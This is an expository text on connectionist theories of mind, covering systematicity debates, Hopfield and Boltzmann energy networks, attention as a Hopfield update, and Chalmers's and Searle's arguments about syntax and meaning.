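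Lormand believed that this argument would survive a switch to finer features that have no names in English, since it requires only that the units stand for features of coffee. However, it also requires each unit to contribute the same meaning to every pattern. That holds in the coffee example because Smolensky labelled the units himself. In a network that learns its own features, what a unit contributes may depend on which other units are active, and then we cannot find the meaning of the pattern by joining the labels with "and". Even where Lormand's reading is right, the constant symbols it finds are symbols for features, and "coffee" still has none. (Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, discussed later, look for constant items of this sort in language models.)

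### Systematic thought

People who can think of a cup of black coffee can also think of a black cup of coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this kind of link between abilities systematicity, and it was their main evidence that thoughts have constituents. If both thoughts contain the same representations of "black", "cup" and "coffee" in different arrangements, anyone who can think one can also think the other.

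They concluded that connectionists face a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of thought. If it explains systematicity through processes that respond to constituents, it is at best a way of implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in sentences. Smolensky hoped that distributed representations would avoid both outcomes. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) used the dilemma against his proposal.

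Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes Fodor and McLaughlin's test, under which one expression is a "Classical" constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. By this test, nothing in the table is a constituent that means "coffee" in both scenes. The cup and can remainders each occur in only one of the two patterns, and the burnt odour occurs in both but does not mean "coffee".

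This matters for systematicity because a reusable part explains why two abilities go together only if it is the same part in both. "Black" in "black coffee" might involve units for a dark liquid, while in "black cup" it might involve units for a dark glaze. A network could then have one pattern and lack the other. Lormand described a related difficulty. The meaning of a complex symbol is supposed to depend on the meanings of its parts, but if a part's meaning changes with the whole it is in, the part's meaning seems to depend on the meaning of the whole instead.

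Lormand also saw that this second difficulty may not apply to the coffee example. In Smolensky's example, one meaning seems to have different symbols in different contexts, which is different from one symbol changing its meaning with context. As long as each coffee pattern means "coffee" on its own, the meaning of the whole can still depend on the meanings of its parts.

Overlapping patterns also make systematicity easier to explain. If each thought had its own unit, as Lormand noted, having a unit for one thought would not guarantee having a unit for a related thought. If both thoughts are patterns over the same units, a network that can have one already has the units it needs for the other. We would still need to explain why the network's weights let it produce both, which Lormand called a programming problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn had not shown to be insoluble.

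Fodor and McLaughlin thought systematicity should follow necessarily from the theory, so a network that merely happens to be systematic was not enough for them. Hadley replied that if their analysis is correct, it is doubtful whether any existing connectionist system meets this requirement. Aydede complained that they treated as obvious the related claim that a constituent can affect processing only if it is literally present. That dispute is mainly about tensor products, Smolensky's later and stricter method of encoding structure. The coffee remainders are literally present as active units, and their weakness is that they vary with context.

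The argument shows that constituents that vary with context cannot guarantee systematic thought by themselves, but a network with such constituents could still be systematic. Its weights and training would then have to explain why, and we should still expect it to fail in some cases where the patterns for a concept have too little in common.

### How much word vectors vary in language models

A language model gives the word "coffee" the same starting vector every time, and the layers then change it according to the surrounding text. We can therefore measure how much of the vector stays constant. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this with a formula that also clarifies Pylyshyn's subtraction. They took the average vector M for a word i used in a grammatical class c, such as "walk" as a verb, and split it into four parts:

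M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word contributes in every class, β is what the class contributes to every word, and γ is the interaction, which is whatever is specific to the combination. Now let the "words" be coffee and nothing, and let the "classes" be cup and can. Subtracting the empty cup from the cup with coffee cancels μ and β, and leaves

α(coffee) − α(nothing) + γ(coffee, cup) − γ(nothing, cup).

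The remainder depends on context, here the container, only through the interaction terms γ. In the nine-feature table, the presence of coffee accounts for 33% of the variation among the four patterns, the container for 47%, and the interaction for 20%.

Houghton and colleagues found an interaction between word and class throughout six pretrained transformers, and it grew from layer to layer. The word and class parts were nearly at right angles, as separate constituents would be, while the interaction overlapped with both. So these vectors have a constant part of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, and a part specific to the combination, as in Smolensky's example.

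To find out where the interaction comes from, they also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how words and classes affected the next token. Even when word and class contributed separately, networks with nonlinear hidden units developed an interaction. Its median size was only about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks, but it was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop this interaction, just as they cannot compute exclusive-or. Some dependence on context is therefore likely in any nonlinear network, even if the language it learns is perfectly regular.

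The constant part may have more to do with the word than with the concept. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activations of feed-forward neurons for 407 words with several senses. In all nine models they tested, the same word in two senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

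Ait Hou and Hwa expressed this gap as a fraction of the full range, from unrelated words at the bottom to the same word in the same sense at the top. In GPT-2, a small early language model, the fraction fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the 12 layers, so a word's spelling matters less as processing continues. They argued that the effect is not simply left over from the starting vectors. But the fraction was 0.71 to 0.88 for those vectors, and we would expect it to start high and then decline if much of the effect were left over.

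This finding bears on Lormand's demand for a label. The word "coffee" gives a language model a ready-made label for the liquid, the granules and the beans. Smolensky's imaginary network had no such label. However, the word "bank" is one label for two unrelated things. Similarity among a word's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has a constant vehicle for the concept.

The label lasts through most of the network. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) examines each token's nearest neighbours among the vectors in a sample of text. In early and middle layers, almost all of them are other occurrences of the same word. By the final layers, the share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the samples with the most varied vocabulary, which is still hundreds of times higher than chance. It probably falls because the last layers prepare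 a prediction of the next token, which brings the vectors of different words with similar continuations closer together.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tracks the vectors for the same ambiguous word in two contexts through GPT-2 and larger Llama and Qwen models. The two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged in the final ones. The study also converted each layer's vectors directly into next-token predictions, which kept diverging through the last layer. As with coffee and tea, the overall similarity of two vectors was a poor guide to their effects, which depend on the particular differences that later weights respond to.

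## Computation as constraint satisfaction and energy minimization

Smolensky treated all the knowledge in a network as a set of soft constraints, one for each connection. A positive weight between two units means that if one is on, the other should be on too, while a negative weight means that the other should be off. The size of the weight is the constraint's strength. Other constraints can override any one of them, so only the whole set has consequences. Similarly, in the last section, the unit for things people buy from a coffee roaster needed at least two active features, because no single weight could bring it past its threshold.

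A rule in a conventional symbolic program is a hard constraint. The rule in the caffeine program, for example, applies regardless of what else is in the program's memory. A network of soft constraints instead has to reach a state that satisfies as many of them as possible, giving priority to the strongest. The networks in this section do this by settling, which means that their units, connected in both directions, keep updating until none of them changes.

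### Harmony and why it never falls

Suppose that each unit is either on or off, and let s_i be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Let w_ij be the weight between units i and j, which is the same in both directions, and let b_i be unit i's bias, a constant input. The harmony of a state is

H = Σ w_ij s_i s_j + Σ b_i s_i

where the first sum counts each pair of units once. A pair adds its weight to H if both units are on, and nothing otherwise. The physicist John Hopfield worked with the energy E = −H, so minimizing energy is the same as maximizing harmony. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, called the same quantity goodness of fit.

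Now let one unit update. Its total input is x_i = Σ w_ij s_j + b_i, where the sum runs over all the other units. Under the threshold rule, it comes on if x_i is positive, goes off if x_i is negative, and stays as it is if x_i is zero. The terms of H that involve unit i add up to s_i x_i, so a change in the unit changes harmony by

ΔH = (new s_i − old s_i) · x_i

A unit that turns on has a positive input, so H rises by x_i. A unit that turns off has a negative input, and removing a negative term also raises H. Every change therefore raises H, so the network can never return to a state it has left. Since it has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing.

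Hopfield published this argument in 1982. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, lists what it depends on. The weights must be symmetric, because otherwise there is generally no single quantity that every update raises. The units must also update one at a time. For example, two units might each have a bias of 1, with a weight of −2 between them. If both are off and update together, each has an input of 1 and comes on. Each then has an input of −1, so both go off, and the cycle repeats forever. If they update one at a time, the first comes on and the second stays off. Even then, the proof guarantees only a local maximum, a state that no change to a single unit can improve.

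### Drawing and withdrawing a conclusion

An example network has units for an oven, a coffee pot and a bathtub. The weights are +2 between oven and pot, −3 between oven and bathtub, and −1 between pot and bathtub, and all biases are zero. We clamp the oven unit on, meaning we hold it on as input, and start with the bathtub on and the pot off. Once the network has settled, we clamp on a fourth unit, "unfurnished", which has a weight of −4 to the pot and no other connections.

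| Step | Input to the updating unit | Pot | Bathtub | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, oven clamped on | – | off | on | −3 |
| Update pot | 2 − 1 = 1 | on | on | −2 |
| Update bathtub | −3 − 1 = −4 | on | off | 2 |
| Clamp "unfurnished" on | – | on | off | −2 |
| Update pot | 2 − 4 = −2 | off | off | 0 |

The network first settles into a state that represents a room with a coffee pot and no bathtub. Updating the bathtub unit first would have given the same result. Harmony drops when we add the fourth unit. This does not contradict the proof, because the drop comes from a change of input rather than an update. The coffee pot unit then turns off, although the oven unit is still on and the weight between the two is still +2.

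In ordinary logic, inference is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add another premise. Smolensky called inference with soft constraints fundamentally nonmonotonic, because new constraints can undo previously valid conclusions.

The same network can also get stuck at a local maximum. If we remove the fourth unit, clamp nothing, and start with only the bathtub on, the inputs are −3 for the oven, −1 for the pot and 0 for the bathtub, so nothing changes. The network stays at a harmony of 0, even though the state with the oven and pot on has a harmony of 2.

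### Storing memories in the weights

Hopfield used settling as a model of memory. A Hopfield network stores a pattern by raising the weights between units that are in the same state in the pattern and lowering the weights between units in different states. Stored patterns then tend to be local maxima of harmony, so a network that starts from a damaged version of a pattern can settle into the complete one. Each weight combines contributions from all the stored patterns, and no pattern can be read from a single weight.

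In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns. Dehghani reversed 28% of the units in one pattern, and the network recovered the original pattern exactly. Storing too many patterns makes them interfere with each other. For large networks of this type and random patterns, the limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit, which would be about 55 for 400 units. Even below the limit, the network can settle into states that nobody stored, such as a "majority vote" of three patterns, which agrees with each of them on about three quarters of the units.

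Other researchers had built associative memories before Hopfield's 1982 work. Dehghani credits Hopfield with uniting them with the physics of systems that settle into low-energy states. In 1984 Hopfield showed that the energy argument also works for units with continuous activations. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton.

### Temperature and statistical inference

Adding randomness can get a network out of a poor local maximum. A unit with input x then turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where T is called the temperature. Units turn on and off almost at random when T is high, and follow the threshold rule more closely as T approaches zero. The Boltzmann machine of Hinton and his colleagues and Smolensky's harmony theory, both from the 1980s, work this way.

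At a fixed temperature, such a network never stops changing, but in the long run the probability of each state is proportional to e^(H/T). The table gives these probabilities for the network with the oven clamped on and no fourth unit.

| Pot | Bathtub | H | T = 4 | T = 1 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 2 | 44% | 86% | 99.97% |
| off | off | 0 | 27% | 12% | 0.03% |
| on | on | −2 | 16% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
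| off | on | −3 | 13% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

In simulated annealing, the network therefore starts at a high temperature, which lets it move between distant states, and then cools, which makes it increasingly favor states with high harmony. If the cooling is slow enough, the probability of ending in a state of maximum harmony approaches 1.

Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, explained why probability should depend exponentially on harmony. If a network consists of two unconnected parts, its harmony is the sum of the parts' harmonies. The parts don't affect each other, so the probability of the network's state should be the product of the probabilities of the parts' states. The only continuous functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials.

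This relation makes settling a kind of statistical inference. Clamping a unit is the same as conditioning on evidence. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a coffee pot is 88% given an oven, and 12% given an oven in an unfurnished room. So the withdrawn conclusion is an ordinary case of new evidence making something less likely.

In harmony theory, Smolensky divided the units into two layers. Feature units describe a situation, and "knowledge atoms" each stand for a combination of feature values that may occur in it. Connections run only between the layers. These networks are also known as restricted Boltzmann machines (Harvard Linguistics, 2025).

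The harmony function for these networks differs slightly from the one above. An active atom contributes its strength multiplied by the following quantity:

(matching features − mismatching features) / (features the atom specifies) − κ

The constant κ sets how closely an atom must match for its activation to raise harmony. To learn, the network strengthens an atom whenever its pattern occurs in the environment and weakens it whenever the pattern occurs while the network runs without input. An atom's strength stops changing, on average, when its pattern is equally common in both conditions.

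### The room network

Rumelhart and colleagues used settling to explain schemas, the background knowledge people use to infer what a typical kitchen or office contains. Earlier researchers had usually represented a schema as a data structure with slots and default values. Their room network has neither such a structure nor a unit for "kitchen".

It has 40 units for descriptions such as "oven", "television", "small" and "window". Two people imagined 16 examples of each of five kinds of room and said which descriptions applied, giving 80 rooms in all. Rumelhart and colleagues then calculated each weight directly from these answers:

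w_ij = ln [ p(both) · p(neither) / ( p(only i) · p(only j) ) ]

Suppose 12 of the 80 rooms had both an oven and a coffee pot, 60 had neither, 4 had only an oven, and 4 had only a pot. The weight would be ln(12 × 60 / (4 × 4)), or about 3.8. It would be zero if the two items were statistically independent, and negative if they appeared together less often than chance would predict. The formula is a shortcut that treats each pair in isolation. Smolensky pointed out that the correct weight between two units typically depends on all the other weights, and that learning procedures have to account for this dependence.

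When Rumelhart and colleagues clamped on "ceiling" and "oven", the network first activated "coffee cup" weakly, then "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", and then "toaster" and "coffee pot". It ended with 15 units on, describing a typical kitchen. The network has 2^40 possible states, or about a trillion, but when they clamped just one description besides "ceiling", it always settled into one of five states, which described a typical kitchen, office, bathroom, living room and bedroom.

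The default values also depended on each other. The typical bedroom was medium-sized, but when the researchers clamped on both "bed" and "sofa", the network settled on a large bedroom with a fireplace, an easy chair and a floor lamp. The typical office had no window or drapes. Adding both lowered the goodness of fit only slightly, while adding just one lowered it much more. The window and drapes therefore act like a small schema inside the office schema, although nobody defined them as a unit.

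The network stores only weights. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that a schema is a pattern these weights produce in response to particular inputs, rather than a stored object. They presented the model as an illustration, not a formal experiment, and slightly changed the data to bring out certain points. The model shows that pairwise constraints can produce schema-like behaviour, but it is not evidence that people's knowledge of rooms works this way.

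### The circuit model

Smolensky developed his circuit model with Mary Riley and Peter DeMarzo for a task whose exact rules are known. A battery drives a current through two resistors in series. One resistance increases, while the other resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same. The task is to determine what happens to the current and to the voltage across each resistor.

The circuit has seven variables: the current, two resistances and their total, and two voltages and their total. Two feature units represent each variable, one for whether it changes and one for whether the change is upward, so there are 14 in all.

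Five equations relate the variables: Ohm's law for each resistor and for the whole circuit, one equation that adds the voltages, and one that adds the resistances. Each equation involves three variables, which can go up, go down or stay the same. For example, if both resistances go up, the total must go up, but if one goes up and the other down, the total can change in any of the three ways. Each equation permits 13 combinations of changes, and each combination has its own knowledge atom, so there are 65 atoms.

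Smolensky cooled the network from a temperature of 4 to 0.25, updating each unit about 500 times on average. In 28 of 30 runs, it reached the correct answer: the total resistance goes up, the current goes down, the voltage across the unchanged resistor goes down, and the voltage across the other goes up.

More surprisingly, the answers emerged in the same order as they would in a symbolic program that applied the equations one after another. Averaged over the 30 runs, the total resistance settled first, then the current, then the two voltages. But in the network, all the variables were changing throughout, and nothing specified an order. The inputs stayed fixed, so the variables most directly tied to them received the most consistent influence and settled first. They then acted as fixed inputs for the rest.

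*A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (1985) says that we can usefully describe a large system as either parallel or serial, depending on the level of detail. It adds that researchers would eventually have to bridge the gap between connectionist and symbolic descriptions.

The model also handles badly posed problems. With κ at 0.75, its final value in Smolensky's runs, each perfectly matching atom contributes 0.25, and a complete solution matches one atom for each of the five equations, for a total harmony of 1.25. Suppose the input is contradictory, with both resistances going up and their total going down. No state can satisfy all five equations, but a state in which the current and all the voltages go up satisfies the other four and has a harmony of 1. In logic, by contrast, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the input is incomplete, several states share the highest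 harmony, and the network settles into one of them.

The model illustrates Smolensky's comparison with classical and quantum mechanics. With a well-posed problem and unlimited time, it always gives the answer that the circuit laws require, as if it contained those laws. Its behavior with less time or worse input shows that it only ever satisfies soft constraints.

The comparison describes this model well, but the model agrees with the laws partly because of how Smolensky built it. He wrote the atoms from the equations, so the network did not have to learn them. The agreement also depends on the matching requirement. At a κ of 0.75, an atom that matches five of its six features contributes (5 − 1)/6 − 0.75, or about −0.08, to harmony. Only perfect matches raise harmony, so the constraints are close to hard ones by the end of the run.

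### Whether settling amounts to following rules

The word "syntactic" has several senses, which the next section separates, but settling clearly differs from what the caffeine program does. The program finds a stored rule, checks its condition and writes its conclusion. The circuit model has no single statement of Ohm's law, because the law is spread over 39 atoms. No atom determines an answer by itself, and further input can reverse any answer the network has reached.

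However, the update rule is still an algorithm, which multiplies, adds and compares the result with a threshold. Renaming the "oven" unit "G0047" would not change how the network settles. Smolensky accepted this and described the internal processes of such networks as "just as formal as syntactic symbol manipulations", because they do not depend directly on what the states represent.

The ability to withdraw conclusions does not completely separate the two approaches either. Smolensky acknowledged that programmers can soften the all-or-nothing steps of a symbolic program, for example by giving its rules numerical strengths. But he argued that they have to add extra mechanisms to do this, while a network behaves this way automatically.

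The two models also give little support to the idea that units have finer meanings than words. "Oven" and "bathtub" are everyday concepts, and "the current goes down" is something a physics student would consciously think. The room network has a distributed representation of "kitchen" but a local representation of "oven". Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that their features were rather high-level, and said that in a more realistic model "television" would itself be a pattern over many units.

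So a network could have constraint satisfaction without distributed representation, or the reverse. The models bear more directly on hypothesis (8c), that exact accounts are tractable only at the level of units. The laws of circuits correctly describe the circuit model's final state under ideal conditions, but not the steps it takes to get there or the errors it makes when it cools too quickly.

### Attention as a step down an energy function

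Transformers mostly do not settle into a stable state, because each layer has its own weights and processes the vectors only once. But attention has an exact mathematical link to a newer kind of Hopfield network.

In this newer kind, the stored patterns ξ₁, ξ₂, … and the current state x are vectors of continuous numbers. Leaving out constants, the energy is

E(x) = ½|x|² − (1/β) ln Σ exp(β ξ_k · x)

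where β acts like the inverse of a temperature. One update replaces x with a weighted average of the stored patterns. The weight of each pattern is proportional to exp(β ξ_k · x), so the patterns most similar to x count for most.

For example, suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state is (0.8, 0.2). If β is 4, one update gives about (0.92, 0.08), and further updates converge on about (0.98, 0.02), close to the first pattern. If β is 1, one update gives about (0.65, 0.35), and further updates converge on the average of the two patterns, (0.5, 0.5).

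An attention head also computes a weighted average. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and uses the resulting weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a theorem by Ramsauer and colleagues that one step of attention is exactly one update of the Hopfield network if the stored patterns serve as both keys and values and β is 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. In attention, the stored patterns come from the text the model is processing, whereas a classical Hopfield network stores its patterns in its weights.

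*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) takes this to mean that every attention head implicitly minimizes such an energy. The paper's method adds random noise to the updates, much as the Boltzmann machine does, to generate varied samples instead of retrieving a stored pattern. Dehghani is more cautious. Trained transformers generally compute keys and values with different weights, so their output is still a weighted lookup but not necessarily a step down this energy function. They also have several heads per layer, feed-forward parts and other operations that the simple Hopfield network lacks.

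*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) extends the energy view to the feed-forward parts, but treats each part of a layer as a single step down an energy function. A single step is not guaranteed to reach a stable state.

Some features of soft constraints carry over to ordinary transformers because they do not depend on settling. A neuron in a feed-forward layer adds up many weighted influences, and a few more words of text can reverse a prediction. But in the models described earlier, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Such a model cannot change its vector for an earlier word the way the small network changed its coffee pot unit. It can only use the new information in the vectors for later words.

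Researchers have also built transformers that minimize an energy. In the Energy Transformer, each update lowers a single energy function that its designers wrote. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes this energy as having an attention part and a Hopfield part, whose patterns the model learns in training. It also proposes an electrical circuit that would carry out the minimization physically.

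In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to learn the energy function. Their model takes a text and a candidate prediction for the next token, and outputs one number, the energy, which should be low if the two fit together. To make a prediction, it starts from a random candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy. The energy quickly reached a low value for common words such as "the", but stayed higher and did not converge for less predictable words such as "fox".

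Energy-based transformers bring back settling in a different form. In the room network, the energy is a sum over pairs of units, so we can read each weight as a constraint between two named features. In an energy-based transformer, a whole transformer computes the energy, and we can't read any single weight there as such a constraint. Only the prediction settles, while the rest of the network runs forward as usual at each step.

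Gladstone and colleagues found that running extra steps and choosing the lowest-energy result from several attempts improved their model's predictions by up to 29%. An ordinary transformer has no comparable way to use more computation on a single token. On text like its training data, the energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) than an ordinary transformer, at 33.4 against 31.4. It did better on three of four other tests, including school mathematics problems, at 43.3 against 49.6. It also improved faster with more data and larger models in these experiments. But the models tested were about a thousand times smaller than the leading models of the time, so the expectation that energy-based models would overtake ordinary transformers at full size was an extrapolation.

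## Whether connectionist processing is syntactic

The rule in the caffeine program is syntactic in at least three ways. It operates without regard to what the symbols mean, it manipulates discrete marks, and it depends on how those marks combine into an expression. Networks have some of these properties but not others, so philosophers who agree about how a network works can still disagree about whether its processing is syntactic.

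### Three senses of "syntactic"

A process is formal if what its states stand for makes no difference to what happens next. This is true of all neural networks, which is why Smolensky called their processes "just as formal" as symbol manipulation.

A process can be reliable without using meaning. In logic, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q" works for any p and q, and proof theory guarantees that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Smolensky saw a counterpart in the statistical inference that some networks perform by settling. He added that the logical account does not explain how a system acquires the knowledge "if p then q", whereas a network's learning procedure extracts such knowledge from its environment.

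"Syntactic" can also mean that a process follows rules for manipulating discrete tokens of fixed types. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa, 1991) describes the classical view of the mind this way. A mark in a program either is COFFEE or is not, while a continuous activation can be 0.56, 0.57 or anything between. Networks of on/off units are harder to classify. Smolensky argued that their ones and zeros are numbers that the network multiplies and adds, not symbols that a program tests to choose its next step. He regarded such networks as simplified versions of continuous ones, and pointed out that Rumelhart and colleagues could train hidden units only after replacing the threshold with a smooth curve. Because discrete and continuous machines can simulate each other, he claimed only that continuous mathematics gives the more powerful description of networks.

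Finally, a process may be sensitive to constituent structure. The caffeine rule applies to any expression of the form (CONTAINS x CAFFEINE), whatever x is. A network with a separate unit for each whole thought cannot work this way, because a unit for "the cup is on the table" has no part that stands for the cup. A distributed network might, depending on its code and its weights. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea describes training a basic deep network as giving it a large set of input–output dispositions. Such a set can cover many cases without including any operation that applies to a structure regardless of what fills it. The systematicity argument, discussed in the next section, is about syntax in this sense.

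| System | Blind to meaning | Rules over discrete tokens | Sensitive to constituent structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network with one on/off unit per thought | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Distributed network with continuous activations | Yes | No | Depends on code and weights |
| Transformer | Yes | Only where text enters and leaves | Depends on weights |

### Chalmers on tokens and representations

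Smolensky called it a "nonissue" whether the mind's programs run on a conventional or a connectionist machine, if the question is only about their syntax. Chalmers (1992) agreed in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, and distinguished the two approaches by how a system's syntax relates to its semantics.

Chalmers uses "computational token" to mean the smallest item that a computation manipulates. A representation is an item that we interpret as standing for something. In a symbolic system, every basic representation is a token, and all other representations are compounds of basic ones. In a subsymbolic system, the tokens are single units and connections, while the representations are patterns over many units, so computation takes place below the level of representation. Chalmers thought "subrepresentational" might have been a better word than "subsymbolic", but considered it too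 late to change.

This definition applies regardless of hardware or architecture, so a conventional computer that simulates a distributed network is performing subsymbolic computation. A network with one unit per concept is symbolic, even though it consists of units and weights. The two codes for drinks in the first section use the same four units and the same arithmetic, yet for Chalmers the local code is symbolic and the distributed one subsymbolic. He also counted as subsymbolic some programs that are not neural networks, such as Mitchell and Hofstadter's model of how people make analogies.

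Chalmers holds that single units carry no meaning, whereas Smolensky holds that they carry meanings finer than those of words, such as the phonetic features in the past-tense network. A unit in that network for "unvoiced, unvoiced, voiced" is a token that also represents something, which makes it a symbol. Taken strictly, Chalmers's definition of subsymbolic computation therefore excludes Smolensky's best-known example.

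We could repair the definition by applying it to one subject matter at a time. The past-tense network would then be symbolic about sounds and subsymbolic about verbs, and the room network would be symbolic about ovens and subsymbolic about kitchens. But then no network would be simply symbolic or subsymbolic. In both networks, the designers chose what the units stand for. When a network learns its own hidden units, someone has to investigate whether any of them stands for anything, so whether a trained network is subsymbolic on Chalmers's test is an empirical question.

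### The bits of a LISP atom

One objection is that this definition makes ordinary programs subsymbolic too. In LISP, a programming language that many early AI researchers used, the basic symbols are called atoms. A computer might store the atom ELEPHANT as eight bits, none of which means "elephant". If the bits are the real tokens, a LISP program also computes below the level of representation.

Chalmers replied that the bits have no separate causal roles. The program always handles all eight together as an arbitrary label, and any other pattern would work as well if no other atom had it. In a distributed representation, each unit has its own effects, and substituting another pattern changes what the representation does.

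Exchanging the stored bits for COFFEE and BEER throughout a program would make no difference, just as renaming COFFEE made none. Suppose we instead exchange the two drinks' patterns in the distributed code, so that coffee is 0 1 0 1 and beer is 1 1 0 0. The unit for drinks that people carry in a thermos flask had weights of 0.5 from the first two units, so it now receives 1.0 for beer and only 0.5 for coffee. Moving the weights to the second and fourth units restores coffee to 1.0, but cocoa's input falls from 0.5 to 0 and lemonade's rises from 0 to 0.5. As Chalmers says, a change that compensates for the exchange interferes with the other representations.

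### Whether a symbolic description exists at a higher level

A system's parts can have separate causal roles without making the system subsymbolic. When a computer adds 5 and 1, it works on the binary numerals 101 and 001 one bit at a time, and each bit has its own effect. If we interpret only whole numerals, each representation is a pattern over several tokens with different effects. But we can describe the machine completely by saying that it adds numbers, without mentioning bits.

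Chalmers therefore added the condition that a model is truly subsymbolic only if we cannot redescribe it as symbolic computation at a higher level. Otherwise the lower level merely implements the symbolic computation. He took this to match Smolensky's hypothesis that the intuitive processor "does not admit" a complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level. He was quoting the short form of the hypothesis, which leaves out the word "tractable". Smolensky used that word in (8c) and later relied on it to answer his critics.

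The omission matters because of an argument in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (Aizawa, 1994). The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson had proposed that minds contain structured representations but that no exact rules govern them. Aizawa defends an objection, which they had considered and rejected, that exact rules for the units, together with an interpretation of the patterns, already yield exact rules for the representations.

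His example has two input units and two output units. The input 0 0 produces the output 0 0, and every other input produces 1 1.

| Input | Interpretation | Output | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | No dog | 0 0 | If there is no dog, do not flee |
| 0 1 | Dog on the right | 1 1 | If there is a dog on the right, flee |
| 1 0 | Dog on the left | 1 1 | If there is a dog on the left, flee |
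| 1 1 | Dogs on both sides | 1 1 | If there are dogs on both sides, flee |

Horgan and Tienson replied with an example of two networks that started from different random weights. Both go into state C when given input A and into state D when given input B. When given A and B together, one network settles into C and the other into D. Horgan and Tienson concluded that there may be no fact about what such a system will do. Aizawa answered that each network still has a definite response, which we can add to its list of rules.

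He is right about that, but the list may be a poor description. If we interpret both 0 0 and 0 1 as "no dog", the first two rules merge into "if there is no dog, flee or do not flee". Aizawa still counts this as a rule without exceptions at the level of representations, yet it predicts less than the rules for the units do. The list also doubles in length with each extra on/off input. Aizawa denied that an appeal to tractability could save Horgan and Tienson's view, but such an appeal does seem necessary for Chalmers's condition. If a list of every input and its output counted as symbolic computation, hardly any network would be subsymbolic.

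A more demanding test is whether an algorithm also predicts what happens when we change the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this idea. On this account, an algorithm describes a network if we can match groups of units to the algorithm's variables so that changing the units has the effects the algorithm predicts.

They illustrate this with a circuit that checks whether its first two inputs match, whether its last two match, and whether those two answers agree. The corresponding network has a pair of hidden units for each pair of inputs. For inputs x₁ and x₂, one unit holds x₁ − x₂ and the other holds x₂ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero, so the two units are equal exactly when the inputs match. Later units combine the pairs into an output that is zero if the two answers agree and positive if they differ.

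For the input 0, 0, 0, 0, both pairs match and the output is zero. We then set the first pair of hidden units to 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first input were 1. According to the circuit, the two answers should now disagree, and the output does become positive. All such substitutions give the result the circuit predicts. This network therefore fails Chalmers's condition, even though the answer to "do the first two inputs match?" depends on two units together.

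The circuit does not match the network in every state. If we force both units in the first pair to 1, the circuit predicts an output of zero because the units are equal, but the network's output is positive. No input produces this state, and Geiger and colleagues exclude such states from the comparison. The result also depends on which ways of matching units to variables we allow. Geiger and colleagues warn that allowing too many could permit too many claims about what a network represents, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether causal abstraction is enough by itself.

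With those qualifications, the test gives Chalmers's condition empirical content. It also shows why we have to ask about particular algorithms. Chalmers (2012) points out in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that any system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones. Finding one symbolic algorithm in a network therefore does not show that the algorithm accounts for everything the network does.

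### Searle's argument about syntax and meaning

Chalmers introduced his distinction to answer the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions by hand and produces fluent written answers in Chinese. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the program would not understand Chinese either. He later reduced the argument to three premises: syntax is not sufficient for semantics, minds have semantic contents, and a program's formal structure completely defines it. From these he concluded that running a program is never sufficient for having a mind.

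The argument concerns content that a mind would have whatever its surroundings, as a brain kept alive in a vat might. That rules out the reply that symbols get their meaning from a computer's cameras and sensors. Chalmers thought this left symbolic systems in a weak position, because the token ELEPHANT has no relevant internal structure and nothing about it makes it better suited to mean "elephant" than "apple". In a network, meanings are supposed to belong to patterns across the units rather than to the units themselves, which are as featureless as the token. These patterns have a rich internal structure that reflects similarities among the things they represent.

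Searle could respond that the patterns still result from syntactic manipulation. Chalmers answered that the same is true of brains, since neurons obey the laws of physics and respond only to physical signals, not to meaning, yet brains have semantic content. He proposed a weaker principle, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics at the same level. This principle applies to words in a sentence and to LISP atoms, but not to distributed networks, where the syntax is at the level of units and the meaning is at the level of patterns.

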